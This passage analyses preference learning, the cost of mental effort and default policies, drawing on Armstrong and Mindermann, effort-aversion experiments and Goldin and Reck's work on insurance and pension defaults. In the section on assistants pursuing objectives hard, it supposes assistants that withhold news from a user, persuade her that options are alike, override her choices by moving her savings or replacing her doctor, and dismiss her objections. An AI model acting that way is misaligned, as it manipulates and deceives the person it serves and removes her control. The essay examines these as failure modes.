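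All four fit her behaviour in every case. More observations of her can't help choose among them, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner already knows what she would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the reward and the planner. Adding a line or two to a program for the woman's behaviour is enough to produce any of the last three explanations. They prove that, in any reasonable programming language, explanations of this kind are among the simplest that fit the behaviour.

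The first explanation is also short when it involves only one threshold, but a sensible account of a whole person would be much longer. It would have to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay, and why the effect is larger when she buys chocolate than wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account is therefore more complex than the absurd ones, though they don't prove it.

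They do prove that any sensible account has an absurd twin of similar length. The twin reverses both parts of the account, so that the woman wants the worse plan but her planner always pursues the opposite of what she wants. The reversals cancel out, and her behaviour stays the same. An assistant that accepted the twin would try to find her the worst plan available.

People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about how people reason and what they are likely to want, and that we don't get these assumptions from observation alone. A preference learner also needs some of these assumptions.

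Resource rationality is a natural candidate. In theory, many biases might be the best use of limited thought in the environments where humans evolved, which would be evidence about how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this briefly but think it would be extremely difficult to work out in practice. They also object that the approach assumes people want roughly what evolution "wants".

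The objection about evolution applies less to the version Lieder and Griffiths defend, which judges people by their own goals. That version rules out anyone whose planner works against her goals, so we can reject both the woman who always chooses what she wants least and the reversed twin.

But assuming resource rationality doesn't rule out the possibility that the woman wants to do exactly what she does. She would need no thought to achieve that goal and would never fail, so she would be resource-rational. To rule this out, a learner also needs an assumption about what people want, for instance that they care about a plan's price and cover rather than about the act of keeping it. She might also care about nothing, in which case no behaviour could be a poor way of pursuing her goals. Resource rationality rules out some of the absurd explanations, but a learner needs further assumptions or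 measurements to rule out the rest.

### Evidence that narrows the possibilities

If we accept some assumptions of this kind, further data become useful. We can vary how hard a choice is while keeping the plans the same. If the woman turns down the new plan when the comparison takes thirty pages but accepts it when it takes one, the learner that ignores mental effort must be wrong, provided that she cares about the plans and not the length of the documents. Varying the stakes helps to distinguish an aversion to effort from a fixed limit on it, and choices among menus measure the aversion more directly.

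Information about how a person reaches a choice can help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. She has a very strong hand, which loses only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. Her call fits two explanations. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have inferred from his confidence that he holds those cards. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it calculates the odds or assesses Bob's behaviour. To do the same for a human, we would have to know what the processes in the brain represent.

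Decision times are much easier to observe. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) use them to solve a problem with inconsistent choices. Suppose a woman picks a broad plan over a cheap one on six occasions out of ten. These choices alone don't show that she prefers the broad plan. It could have seemed $100 better to her on those six occasions, while the cheap plan seemed $400 better on the other four. The cheap plan would then seem $100 better on average.

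People usually decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. In this example, she would therefore choose the cheap plan quickly and the broad plan slowly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that her choices reveal the broad plan to be at least as good for her, whatever form the noise takes, if

F_cheap(t) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] · F_broad(t) for every time t

where p is how often she picks the broad plan, F_cheap(t) is the proportion of her choices of the cheap plan that she makes within time t, and F_broad(t) is the same for the broad plan. Put another way, at whatever moment we stop the clock, she must have picked the broad plan at least as often as the cheap one by then. Suppose she makes 100 choices and picks the broad plan 60 times. If 20 of her choices of the cheap plan took under five seconds, and only 10 of her choices of the broad plan did, the condition fails, and we can't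 tell which plan she prefers.

If the noise is symmetric, an AI can also use her response times to infer her preference between plans she has never compared. Suppose she usually picks her old plan over either plan A or plan B, but decides more slowly when the alternative is plan A. Plan A must then be closer in value to her old plan, so she prefers plan A to plan B.

All of this assumes that people decide quickly because the choice is clear, but they may also do so to avoid mental effort. A woman who renews her insurance in two seconds may not have considered the alternatives. A learner that treated her speed as evidence of a strong preference would repeat the no-cost learner's mistake with more confidence. Decision times should be a more reliable measure of preference strength when she has no default and can see the relevant facts at a glance.

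### Why a perfect estimate would leave π open

Suppose all these methods succeed, and a learner knows exactly what each plan is worth to the woman and how strongly each kind of thinking deters her. It can still describe her in two ways. In one, her reward is the value of the plan minus a penalty for thinking, and she pursues it without error. In the other, her reward is the value of the plan alone, and she plans as if thinking reduced that reward, though it doesn't.

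Moving one term from the reward to the planner turns the first description into the second. Both predict the same behaviour whatever the stakes, the difficulty or the options available, because the terms still add up to the same total. Preferring the simpler description doesn't help us choose between them, since moving a term hardly changes the length of the program. This is a small version of Armstrong and Mindermann's result. We can easily dismiss their absurd explanations with some common sense, but both explanations here are sensible, and so are intermediate ones that move only part of the term.

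Behaviour that changes over time doesn't show which answer is right either. If the woman would give up only $200 in March to avoid comparing plans in November, but $400 when November comes, a learner can't infer from the choices alone that the March choice is the better guide. Its designer has to make that judgement or find other evidence about what thinking is like for her.

### What happens when an assistant pursues each objective hard

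The value of π matters more as an assistant can do more. Suppose the cost-keeping learner estimates that small decisions deter the woman as if each cost her $10, and that she makes 300 of them a year. If the assistant takes over all of them and its choices are on average $6 worse than hers, it counts a gain of $4 on each, or $1,200 a year. If the decisions really cost her only $2 each, she loses $4 on each.

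This objective counts the quality of her choices, so it would work well if the learner had measured the real cost of mental effort. But an as-if cost can include forgetfulness, present bias and fear of mistakes, and the assistant tries to spare her that entire cost. The learner may also apply an estimate from insurance forms to decisions she enjoys, such as planning a holiday.

Besides doing her thinking for her, an assistant can improve its score by giving her less to think about. If her doctor leaves the network, telling her may lead her to spend an evening comparing plans, so the assistant will keep quiet whenever it expects that effort to outweigh what she would gain from the news. It could save her even more effort by persuading her that all the plans are much the same. It would then be treating freedom from thought as something to maximise, although she only wanted to avoid some tedious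 comparisons.

The assistant's influence can also mislead the learner. Armstrong and Mindermann describe systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the resulting sales that people really like the products. Similarly, if an assistant discourages the woman from thinking about her insurance, the record of her behavior will suggest that she doesn't want to think about it.

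The cost-dropping learner has the opposite fault. It infers what the woman would choose if thinking took no effort, so the assistant serves a version of her who has compared every option. A powerful assistant could change her plan several times a year, move her savings and replace her doctor, each time for a small advantage that she would appreciate only after weeks of study. She might not recognise the resulting arrangements as hers, or understand why anyone would think she wanted them.

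If the assistant can also influence what she does, it has a reason to override her. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an agent that can either let a person act for herself or override her behaviour. If she doesn't pursue her reward perfectly, the agent always scores higher by overriding her, even if it only makes her pursue that same reward more effectively. They conclude that a robot that best served human preferences "would take control away from an irrational human".

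Armstrong and Mindermann also try to define when an agent overrides a person's preferences. Their definition refers to how far her behaviour falls short of her reward so, oddly, an agent that declines to make her perfectly rational also counts as overriding her. They acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet capture self-determination. An assistant built on it would have reason to value the woman's control over her own insurance only as a means to a better plan.

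If she objects, the cost-dropping learner can attribute her objection to too little thought, because it already expects her to refuse good offers when they take effort to assess. That explanation will sometimes be correct, but at other times she will object because the learner has misjudged what she wants. If it dismisses all her objections this way, it will never discover those mistakes.

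## How closely avoidance of thinking tracks a real cost

A designer can't infer the normative share, π, from a record of choices. He can instead ask why people avoid thinking, since some explanations imply that the effort would hurt them and others imply that it wouldn't. He can also look at experiments on what people feel during hard thinking, what they give up to avoid it, and how well they predict those feelings.

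### What each explanation implies

Economists have several explanations for why people stay with a default, and Goldin and Reck work out what each implies for π. The table applies these explanations to the woman who acts as if leaving her old insurance plan costs $400.

| Why she keeps the old plan | π |
|---|---|
| Comparing plans really would take $400 worth of effort | 1 |
| She dislikes the effort but expects more of it than there would be | Between 0 and 1 |
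| She is present-biased and knows it | β, her present-bias factor |
| She never considers switching | 0 |
| She has a habit of sticking with whatever is in place | 0 |
| She wrongly takes the default as a recommendation | 0 |
| She hates giving up a plan she already has | Disputed, from 0 to 1 |
| She expects less effort than there would be | Above 1 |

In the entry for present bias, β is a number below 1 by which she multiplies all future benefits because they aren't immediate. It is unrelated to the β of the Boltzmann model. Let c be the effort of comparing plans and δ her ordinary discount for having to wait. She switches if βδ times the gain is larger than c, so her as-if cost is c/(βδ). By her own long-run standard, the gain only has to exceed c/δ, which is β times her as-if cost, so π equals β.

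This assumes she realises she will be just as present-biased next time. If the effort costs her $200, β is one half and there is no ordinary discounting, she then acts as if the cost were $400. If she thinks there is an even chance she will follow her long-run preferences next time, waiting looks more attractive, so she acts as if the cost were $600 and π falls to one third. If she is certain she will do it next time, she puts it off forever, however much she would gain, and π is 0.

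Comparing the plans would take $200 worth of effort in all three cases, and only the as-if cost, the one that fits her behaviour, changes. A π near 0 therefore doesn't show that thinking would be painless, since something else may have inflated the as-if cost.

More than one explanation can also apply to the same customer. If the effort really costs her the equivalent of $100, she expects it to cost $200, and present bias doubles that to $400, then π is one quarter. Another customer with the same record may have forgotten about her plan. Goldin and Reck stress that people can differ in this way, so even a correct average could be wrong for most of them.

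They also note that π might exceed 1 if people don't fully notice the cost of choosing, or if they overestimate what they will gain from it. Someone who expects comparing plans to take ten minutes may act as if it costs her $50, then spend a miserable evening she would have paid $150 to avoid. The real cost is three times the one she acted on, so her π is 3. An assistant that trusted her choices would encourage her to think more than is good for her.

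Economists sometimes have to pick a figure anyway. In a 2015 study of pension defaults, Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov chose an assumption because it seemed reasonable to them. Goldin and Reck consider it roughly equivalent to π = 0.01, which would put the real burden of comparing plans at $4 for the woman with the insurance plan.

### How unpleasant hard thinking is

In 2010 Kool and co-authors introduced a test of whether people avoid mental effort. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* describes an exact replication of one version. A participant sees a number from 1 to 9, other than 5. If the number is blue, she decides whether it is higher or lower than 5, and if it is yellow, whether it is odd or even. Before each number appears, she picks one of two coloured balls. With one ball, the task changes 90 per cent of the time, and with the other, 10 per cent. She makes 600 choices. According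 to *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance*, the original instructions allowed people to switch between the options whenever they liked, and to favour one if it began to seem preferable.

Most people come to favour the option with less switching between tasks. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, about 800 participants chose it 65 per cent of the time. People with higher IQs avoided switching slightly more, so inability doesn't seem to explain the avoidance, although they may just have noticed sooner which option had less switching. The preference can be stronger when the tasks themselves differ. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, participants could either judge quantities or do an easier task based on colour, and they chose the easier task on 87 per cent of trials.

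These tests show that people avoid effort when they lose nothing by doing so. *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013) measured how much they would give up to avoid it, using a memory task called the N-back. Letters appear one at a time, and the participant says whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. The task gets harder as N increases, from easy at 1 to very hard at 4.

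Twenty-five younger and 25 older adults practised the task at several levels. They then chose between repeating a hard level for $2 and repeating the 1-back for less. If a participant chose the hard level, the researchers raised the offer for the 1-back, and if she chose the 1-back, they lowered it. After six choices, the researchers knew roughly what offer would make her indifferent between the two. They picked one of her choices at random and had her repeat the level she had chosen for the amount offered. They told her that the pay depended on keeping up her effort and not on how well she did.

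On average, younger adults would give up $1.02 of the $2 to do the 1-back instead of the 4-back, and older adults $1.60. People made more mistakes at the harder levels, but task difficulty still predicted their choices after the researchers adjusted for accuracy and speed, so fear of mistakes probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

In *Forced choices reveal a trade-off between cognitive effort and physical pain*, Vogel, Savelson and colleagues (2020) tested mental effort against pain instead of money. Participants chose repeatedly between 20 seconds of the N-back, a memory task, and 20 seconds of heat on the forearm. Each had five levels, adjusted to the participant's memory and sensitivity to pain. Participants chose the heat about 28 per cent of the time, and more often as the memory task became harder. The 28 per cent figure depends on which levels the researchers offered.

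In the model that best fitted people's choices, the unpleasantness of the memory task rises with the square of its level, so moving from the 3-back to the 4-back adds seven times as much as moving from the 0-back to the 1-back. But effort didn't affect people exactly as pain did. They chose the memory task faster when the heat on offer was more intense, but they didn't choose the heat faster when the memory task was harder. Vogel and colleagues suggest that pain creates an urge to escape that mental effort may not.

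Several of the explanations that lower π don't apply to Westbrook's experiment. The participants had just done the tasks, so they had a fair idea of what they were avoiding. The researchers asked them to make each choice, so nobody could forget to. The effort and the pay were close together in time, so present bias could have had little effect. The pay people gave up should therefore be closer to the real cost than the $400 inferred from insurance renewals.

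We can use these prices to check the $400. A run of 64 letters takes about four or five minutes, so the younger adults wanted roughly $12 to $16 an hour to do the 4-back rather than the 1-back, and the older adults wanted $18 to $26. At these rates, a four-hour evening with insurance tables would cost the woman between about $50 and $100, which would put π between one eighth and one quarter. The comparison is crude because four hours may be much more than 50 times as bad as five minutes, people who volunteer for experiments may mind the effort less than most, and the insurance tables may be easier than the 4-back. Still, the evening would have to be exceptionally unpleasant to account for the full $400.

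### Discomfort, memory and dread

People who say that a task takes a lot of effort don't always mind doing it again. Hsu, Propp and colleagues (2018), in *Mental effort and discomfort*, had 401 participants add a stream of numbers for several minutes and rate their effort and discomfort after every 15 sums. Participants who reported more effort also tended to report more discomfort, with a correlation of 0.61. But as the task went on, effort ratings fell slightly while discomfort ratings rose slightly.

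Afterwards, the researchers asked people how willing they would be to do another such task. Those who had felt more discomfort at the end were less willing, but ratings of effort did not predict willingness. The strongest predictor was how well people thought they had done, though their actual accuracy made no clear difference. The effects were modest, with discomfort explaining about 5 per cent of the variation in willingness and people's opinion of their own performance another 8 per cent.

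This suggests that an assistant shouldn't estimate the woman's burden only from how hard she has to work. If she feels confident that she is choosing well, she may mind an hour with the tables less than ten minutes of feeling lost. It also supports the suspicion that part of her $400 reflects a dread of choosing wrong.

Memory is a further problem, because people's memory of their discomfort depended mainly on its worst and last moments, and the length of the task made no clear difference. Research on painful medical procedures found the same pattern. Hsu and colleagues also describe an experiment by Finn in which students learned a short list of difficult Spanish words, and a longer list with just as many difficult words followed by some easier ones. The students preferred to repeat the longer list, which they remembered as less difficult and less uncomfortable, although it was more work.

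Even someone who has compared insurance plans many times may misjudge how unpleasant the next comparison will be. She may overestimate the unpleasantness if last year's comparison ended with a frustrating hour on hold to the insurer, or underestimate it if it ended when she found a better plan.

People may also find the prospect of effort worse than the effort itself. *Bumpy ride ahead* (Oz-Cohen, Berkovich and Meiran, 2024) reports that researchers broadly agree that anticipated effort is unpleasant, but disagree about whether effort is unpleasant while people are making it. Some of the evidence comes from Stroop tasks, in which a word such as "red" may appear in blue ink. People react badly to the mismatched words when they have only seen them, but in one study they reacted well after responding to them correctly. One explanation is that people expect to fail at hard tasks, so success is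 a pleasant surprise.

If that applies to insurance, the woman dreads the tables more than is warranted, and her π is below 1. But according to Oz-Cohen and colleagues, a 2024 meta-analysis by David, Vassena and Bijleveld suggests that effort is also unpleasant while people are making it. Both may be true, since work can be a strain while it lasts and success can be enjoyable afterwards. An estimate of the real cost then depends on whether it includes the satisfaction of having finished.

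### When people choose the harder task

Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola called it the "effort paradox" that people who generally avoid effort sometimes seek it out. Westbrook and colleagues found that some people always took the easy task, the 1-back, and others always took the hard one. Because the 1-back never paid more than $2, the experiment couldn't distinguish people who didn't mind the hard task from people who would have paid to do it.

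Differences in ability may explain some of the paradox, since a task that is hard for most people may be easy for the person who chooses it. *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* reports two experiments in which people strongly preferred the easier of two tasks overall, but some chose the harder one at times, especially for a larger reward. How much the harder task slowed a person down helped predict these choices. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* accounted for differences in skill and found that when two levels of difficulty were close together, participants were fairly indifferent between them overall, and some preferred the harder one.

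How people feel about effort also seems to depend on whether they choose to make it. *Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports* distinguishes the effort a task requires from the effort a person decides to put in. People associated the first with negative feelings and the second with positive ones, perhaps because they felt more in control. If so, the real burden of comparing plans depends partly on the assistant's approach. The woman may hate spending an evening on the tables if the assistant won't renew her plan until she does, but mind it much less if she has decided to sort out her finances.

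Experience may also change the cost. Clay and co-authors reported in 2022 that people who had been rewarded for effort on a memory task later chose harder arithmetic problems, even though they knew they would get no further reward. If people can learn to like effort, a learner that measures the woman's aversion today shouldn't treat it as permanent, especially because an assistant that does her thinking could change how much practice she gets.

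### Whether thinking itself is unpleasant

In 2014, Timothy Wilson and co-authors made a much broader claim, that many people find being alone with their thoughts so unpleasant that they prefer an electric shock. They left students alone in a room for 15 minutes to entertain themselves with their thoughts. The students could also press a button to give themselves a shock, which they had tried beforehand. Of the 42 who had said they would pay to avoid another shock, 18 pressed the button at least once.

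Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014) reexamined the original data in *Is thinking really aversive?* and disagreed. Across the earlier studies in the series, people rated their enjoyment of the thinking period at 5.2 on a 9-point scale whose midpoint meant "somewhat enjoyable". Those who shocked themselves enjoyed the period about as much as those who didn't. When the 18 people who shocked themselves were asked why, 14 mentioned curiosity or interest in the shock, and four mentioned boredom. Twelve of them had spent the time on pleasant thoughts, such as holidays and friends.

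Wilson's team also found that people preferred activities such as watching television to just thinking. Fox and colleagues reply that something can be less enjoyable than television without being unpleasant. They add that most people would soon stop enjoying chocolate if they had to eat it continuously for 12 minutes.

*Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (Eder, Maas and colleagues, 2022) reports four experiments with 254 people that tested the two explanations. The researchers reasoned that someone who only wants a distraction from thinking should choose the weakest shock. In the first experiment, participants could press buttons for a mild shock, a familiar one, a strong one, or one of random strength. Of the 70 participants, 62 shocked themselves, and most of them tried every button. In later experiments, people still gave themselves painful shocks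 when they could press a button that produced no shock, and when the researchers helped them think of something pleasant.

Eder and colleagues conclude that curiosity explains the shocks better than escape from thinking does. Boredom probably plays a part too, since people who found the first experiment more boring gave themselves more shocks. Curiosity is less likely to explain the choices in Vogel's experiment, because it wouldn't make people accept heat more often as the memory task became harder.

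The dispute has only limited relevance to effort aversion, because Wilson's participants were mostly daydreaming, which is very different from checking deductibles in a table. If Fox and colleagues are right that daydreaming is mildly pleasant, people may still dislike directed thought, all the more because it interrupts the daydream. But the shock experiment is a useful warning against inferring from people's behaviour how unpleasant they find thinking. Most of the students who gave themselves a painful shock during the fifteen minutes of thinking said they were curious, yet they behaved just as they would have if they had found thinking worse than pain.

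### Where the cost comes from

If we knew why mental effort feels bad, we could better judge whether the feeling reflects a loss. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026), in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, review three accounts of the feeling and conclude that researchers haven't agreed on its cause.

The first starts from opportunity cost and adds an explanation of why the mind has a bottleneck. Different tasks share the same mental representations, which helps people learn and apply what they know in new situations but makes the tasks interfere with each other when done at once. Effort would then feel costly because it occupies representations that other tasks also use.

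Otto and colleagues find a gap in the opportunity-cost account. If a participant's best alternative to the memory task is daydreaming, she gives up the same daydream at every level, so the 3-back should feel no worse than the 2-back. A defender can reply that the 2-back leaves some room for daydreaming and the 3-back leaves less. Otto and colleagues accept that this reply might work, but they worry that "opportunity cost" is flexible enough to fit almost any result.

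On the second account, the cost depends on how far thinking moves a person from what she was already inclined to do. The measure is

D = Σ q(a) · log₂( q(a) / p(a) )

where p(a) is the probability that she would take action a before thinking, and q(a) is the probability afterwards. If she is certain after thinking, picking one of two equally likely plans takes 1 bit of information, and picking one of 12 takes about 3.6. If habit makes her 95 per cent likely to renew, renewing takes less than 0.1 bits and switching takes 4.3. The account therefore predicts that she will find it costly to leave a default, but we can't tell from a number of bits how unpleasant she would find it.

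The third account is that controlled thinking takes more energy than other brain activity. It depends on patterns of activity that are hard to reach and keep up because of how brain regions are connected. The brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy, but only about a fifth of that, or around 4 per cent of the total, varies with what a person is doing. Saving this energy mattered much more to ancestors who were short of food than it does to a well-fed woman with insurance tables in front of her. Otto and colleagues cite experiments in which flies and mice formed better long-term memories after researchers removed a limit on the energy supply to their memory circuits. The brain may therefore save energy at the expense of thinking even when food is plentiful.

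The accounts differ on what the woman loses. If her discomfort reflects what else she could do with her attention, it is a sensible warning on a busy evening, but perhaps a false one when she has nothing better to do. If it reflects energy use, the warning is mostly out of date. Either way, she still feels it, just as a person can suffer from a fever that does more harm than the infection. Explaining where the discomfort comes from can therefore show that it is a bad guide to other losses, but not that the discomfort itself is no loss.

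None of this fits very well with flow, in which a person is so absorbed in a demanding task that it hardly feels like effort. One proposal in the review is that people feel effort when they spend resources without noticing any progress. This would help explain why the 3-back feels worse than the 1-back, since people find it harder to tell how well they are doing on the 3-back. If the proposal is right, an assistant could also reduce the burden without taking over the work, for example by showing the woman after each answer how many plans she has ruled out.

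### Whether people judge the cost correctly

Outside the laboratory, some of the best evidence comes from health insurance. Goldin and Reck discuss two studies, by Abaluck and Adams and by Heiss and co-authors, that estimate how high the cost of switching plans would have to be to explain people's choices. The estimate is thousands of dollars if the researchers assume that everyone considers the alternatives, but it falls to hundreds once they allow for people who weren't paying attention.

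Suppose 100 customers could each gain $1,000 by switching, and only 20 do. If all 100 considered it, 80 of them act as if switching costs at least $1,000. But if only 25 looked at the alternatives, 20 of those 25 act as if it costs less than $1,000. The 75 who never looked provide no evidence about how burdensome they would find switching.

If the as-if cost falls from $2,000 to $500 in this way, and the inattention is accidental, then π is at most one quarter, unless people underestimate the effort. It could be lower, because the remaining $500 may include present bias or exaggerated fears about paperwork. But inattention can also be deliberate. Someone may leave the insurer's letter unopened because she knows it will lead to an evening of comparing plans. Goldin and Reck point out that if people stay with a default because they are reluctant to pay attention, we still have to decide how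 much paying attention would really cost them. They also cite a savings experiment by Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani in which the mental cost of choosing a plan was an important cause of default effects.

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested people's forecasts more directly in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*. They asked 401 people to predict how long 24 short tasks would take them alone and with help, which came from an AI for some participants and from another person for others. Another 836 people did the tasks, either alone or with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The tasks ranged from naming an Olympic medallist to summarising a long article.

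On average, people accurately predicted how long tasks would take them without the AI. They expected the AI to save them more than a minute per task, but it saved no significant amount of time overall. Those who used it took 58 seconds longer than the other group had predicted. It saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. On one logic problem, people expected it to save more than two minutes, but it slowed them down by almost two minutes because they had to work through a long and confusing answer. The model took only about three seconds to respond, and people spent the rest of the time writing requests and dealing with the replies. A faster model would therefore have made little difference, though one that gave clearer answers might have helped.

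These results give little support to the idea that people avoid thinking because they overestimate how long it takes. Participants underestimated their unaided time by about 29 seconds on tasks that involved processing and combining information, which are the tasks most like comparing insurance plans. But they didn't predict how much effort the tasks would take, and someone who knows how long a task will take can still misjudge how unpleasant it will be.

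The AI did make the work feel easier. On a seven-point scale that combined mental demand, hurry, stress and similar ratings, people who used it scored 0.61 points lower on average. Yu and colleagues suggest that people may mistake saved effort for saved time. People who said they disliked thinking also expected the AI to save them more time. The evidence for this link is weak, since it comes from two questions on a longer scale and only just reached statistical significance.

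Whether these people would be wrong to use the AI depends on π. Suppose a man hands a simple task to an AI because he expects to save a minute. He saves no time but finds the work less tiring. He has made a mistake if only his time matters, but if his effort also counts, he may have made the right choice for the wrong reason. An assistant that talked him out of using the AI by correcting his forecast would then leave him worse off.

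### Whether a felt cost should count

Better experiments could settle much of this. Researchers could ask people to predict how unpleasant it will be to compare insurance plans, then ask them how it feels while they do it. The answers would show whether people find the task unpleasant and how accurately they predict that. If the woman expected an awful evening and had a mildly boring one, even a defender of the value reading would agree that her π is well below 1.

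But suppose she expects an awful evening and has one. Someone who considers her aversion a value to respect would count her discomfort as they would an evening of toothache. Someone who considers it a limitation might compare it to a fear of flying. The fear is real, but a friend who wants her to see the world would help her get over it rather than advise her to stay at home. The comparison helps in deciding whether she would be better off without the aversion, but it is a weaker argument for setting π at 0 now, because a person who is still terrified when she boards the plane will have a terrible flight.

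Anyone who holds that π is 0 even though she suffers has to say that this kind of suffering doesn't make her life go worse. A follower of Mill might similarly say that the effort is unpleasant but does her enough good to make up for it. That is a claim about what is good for people, and no rating of discomfort could confirm or refute it.

People who agree that the discomfort of mental effort counts still have to decide how to measure it. The students in Finn's experiment did more work with the longer list, and presumably felt more discomfort in total, but they remembered it as easier and would rather have repeated it. An assistant would give them the shorter list if it measured their total discomfort, but the longer one if it went by their memories or choices.

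## Why the best default depends on how much the effort counts

If an assistant presses the woman to compare insurance plans and she switches, her welfare changes by 300 − 400π dollars, so she is better off only if π is below 0.75.

Now suppose the assistant reads the tables and fills in the forms, which leaves her with a quarter of the effort. The change becomes 300 − 100π, a gain of at least $200 for any π from 0 to 1. She gains $200 even if the remaining $100 is all genuine strain and the $300 the assistant removed was never a real cost. She would also accept this help without pressure, because the as-if cost is now smaller than the gain.

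A smaller reduction in effort can also persuade her to switch, but how much she gains depends heavily on π. If a simpler form lowers the as-if cost from $400 to $290, she gains $10 on the value reading and $300 on the limitation reading. Goldin and Reck make the same point about the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American benefit that many eligible people never claim. Making the credit slightly easier to claim brings in people who were already close to claiming it. They gain little if claiming was as much trouble as their behaviour implied, and much more if they had exaggerated the trouble or forgotten about the credit.

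Goldin and Reck also consider removing a health plan that has become worse than another in every respect. If the people in it have to choose again, the value reading implies that they can only lose, since they would already have switched if they had thought it worth the trouble. The limitation reading implies that they get a better plan and lose almost nothing. The two readings no longer disagree if somebody moves them to the better plan instead.

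The two readings therefore differ mainly when nobody else can do the thinking. For example, only the woman can say how much she would mind changing doctors, or she may refuse to accept a plan until she has read the tables herself.

### Who gains and who loses when a default changes

Employers and companies whose assistants serve many customers have to set one default for people who want different things. Goldin and Reck analyse this problem by grouping people by what they would do under each default. Suppose a firm with 100 employees is considering changing its default insurance from plan A to plan B, and every employee acts as if choosing a plan costs $400.

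| Employees | Their best plan beats A by | Their best plan beats B by | What they do | Effect of the change on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $900 | $900 | Leave either default | None |
| 20 | $300 | $700 | Stay with A but leave B | Gains $300, bears $400π |
| 30 | $600 | $200 | Leave A but stay with B | Loses $200, saves $400π |
| 40 | $300 | $200 | Stay with either default | Gains $100 |

The total change in welfare is

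20(300 − 400π) − 30(200 − 400π) + 40 × 100 = 4,000 + 4,000π

dollars, so plan B is the better default whatever π is.

The firm could also set no default and require everyone to make an active choice. Compared with making plan B the default, this affects only the 70 employees who would have stayed with B. Each gets a plan worth $200 more but bears $400π in effort, so active choice is better if π is below 0.5. Compared with making plan A the default, it affects 60 employees, who each gain $300 and bear the same $400π, so active choice is better if π is below 0.75. Active choice is therefore the best of the three policies when π is below 0.5 and the worst when π is above 0.75.

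Goldin and Reck prove that something similar holds for any set of options. Making everyone choose changes nothing for people who would have left the default anyway. The others stay because their best option beats the default by an amount, g, that is no larger than their as-if cost, γ. Making such a person choose changes her welfare by g − πγ. Because g is between 0 and γ, this change is never negative when π is 0 for everyone and never positive when π is 1 for everyone, whichever default we compare with active choice. Active choice therefore gives the highest welfare of any default when π is 0 and the lowest when π is 1, and usually for a range of values near each extreme as well. The exception is when everyone wants the same option, because the employer can then make it the default and nobody has to choose.

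In the theory, how the employer gets employees to make an active choice doesn't matter. The employer can require a decision as a condition of employment, or set a penalty default, an option so bad that everyone opts out of it. Goldin and Reck's example of a penalty default is a law under which anyone who dies without a will forfeits their whole estate.

In practice some people may stay with a bad default. In *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, Beshears, Guo and colleagues studied a retirement plan with a much higher default than those in earlier research. A quarter of employees had not opted out 12 months after they were hired. Some of them may have wanted to save that much, but a high default doesn't make everyone choose. An assistant that let the woman's insurance lapse to make her pick a plan might leave her uninsured.

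### The pension results

Goldin and Reck apply their theorem to 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many American employers offer. The figures here come from their February 2020 manuscript. They reach the same general conclusion in their 2022 article, that finding the best policy requires settling how much of the as-if cost is real.

Their data record how much newly eligible employees chose to contribute at a firm that adds 50 cents to each dollar contributed, up to 6 per cent of pay. From these choices they estimate how much employees wanted to contribute and the as-if cost of leaving the default, meaning the cost that employees' choices imply. About 60 per cent of employees acted as if leaving had some cost. The average as-if cost across all employees was $2,028 at the median salary of $40,000, and for one employee in ten it was more than 15 per cent of salary, or $6,000 at the median.

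Among defaults between 0 and 15 per cent of pay, Goldin and Reck found that 6 per cent was best at every π, because the employer's contribution stops growing there. When they also allowed the firm to make everyone choose, active choice was better than the 6 per cent default only if π was below about 0.08.

The threshold of 0.08 is a small share of a very large as-if cost. For the employee on the median salary, it means that choosing would really have to cost $162 on average before the firm should prefer the default. She earns roughly $19 an hour, so that is more than eight hours' work. Goldin and Reck suspect that most people would find this implausible. Filling in the forms usually takes less than an hour, although finding out which option is best takes longer. If the whole job took two hours, employees would have to value their time at about $80 an hour. The prices from the memory experiments,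 at most about $100 for an evening, also suggest that $162 is too high.

On this evidence the firm should make people choose. But wrongly requiring active choice would cause a far larger loss than wrongly setting a default. Goldin and Reck compare both policies with an ideal in which everyone gets her favourite option without any effort. At the median salary, the average loss with the 6 per cent default is between $160 and $200 for any value of π. With active choice, it ranges from $0 to $1,760. If every value of π from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the expected loss is about $160 with the default and $920 with active choice. The default is safer because the people who opt out of it mostly have low as-if costs, whereas active choice also imposes the effort on people who seem to find it most burdensome.

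These results assume that people who choose for themselves choose well. If they still save too little, active choice becomes less attractive. Goldin and Reck estimate that it is never the best policy, even at π = 0, once each extra dollar of savings benefits employees by over 4.5 cents more than they take into account. This corresponds to saving about 7 per cent too little on average. If the errors are much larger, the best default rises to the maximum of 15 per cent, because a high default increases the savings of people who never make a choice. Economists disagree about how common such errors are. Goldin and Reck cite estimates that anywhere from less than half to more than 80 per cent of people save the right amount.

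The woman can make mistakes too. Suppose that after an evening studying the tables, she picks the better plan four times out of five and otherwise picks one that is $200 worse than her old plan. Comparing plans then gains her only $200 on average, so it stops being worthwhile when π reaches 0.5 instead of 0.75.

### Choosing the default that fewest people leave

In 2003, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed the simpler rule of setting the default that the fewest people opt out of. In the firm with 100 employees, 40 people leave plan A and 30 leave plan B, so plan B becomes the default. This is the best policy if π is above 0.5.

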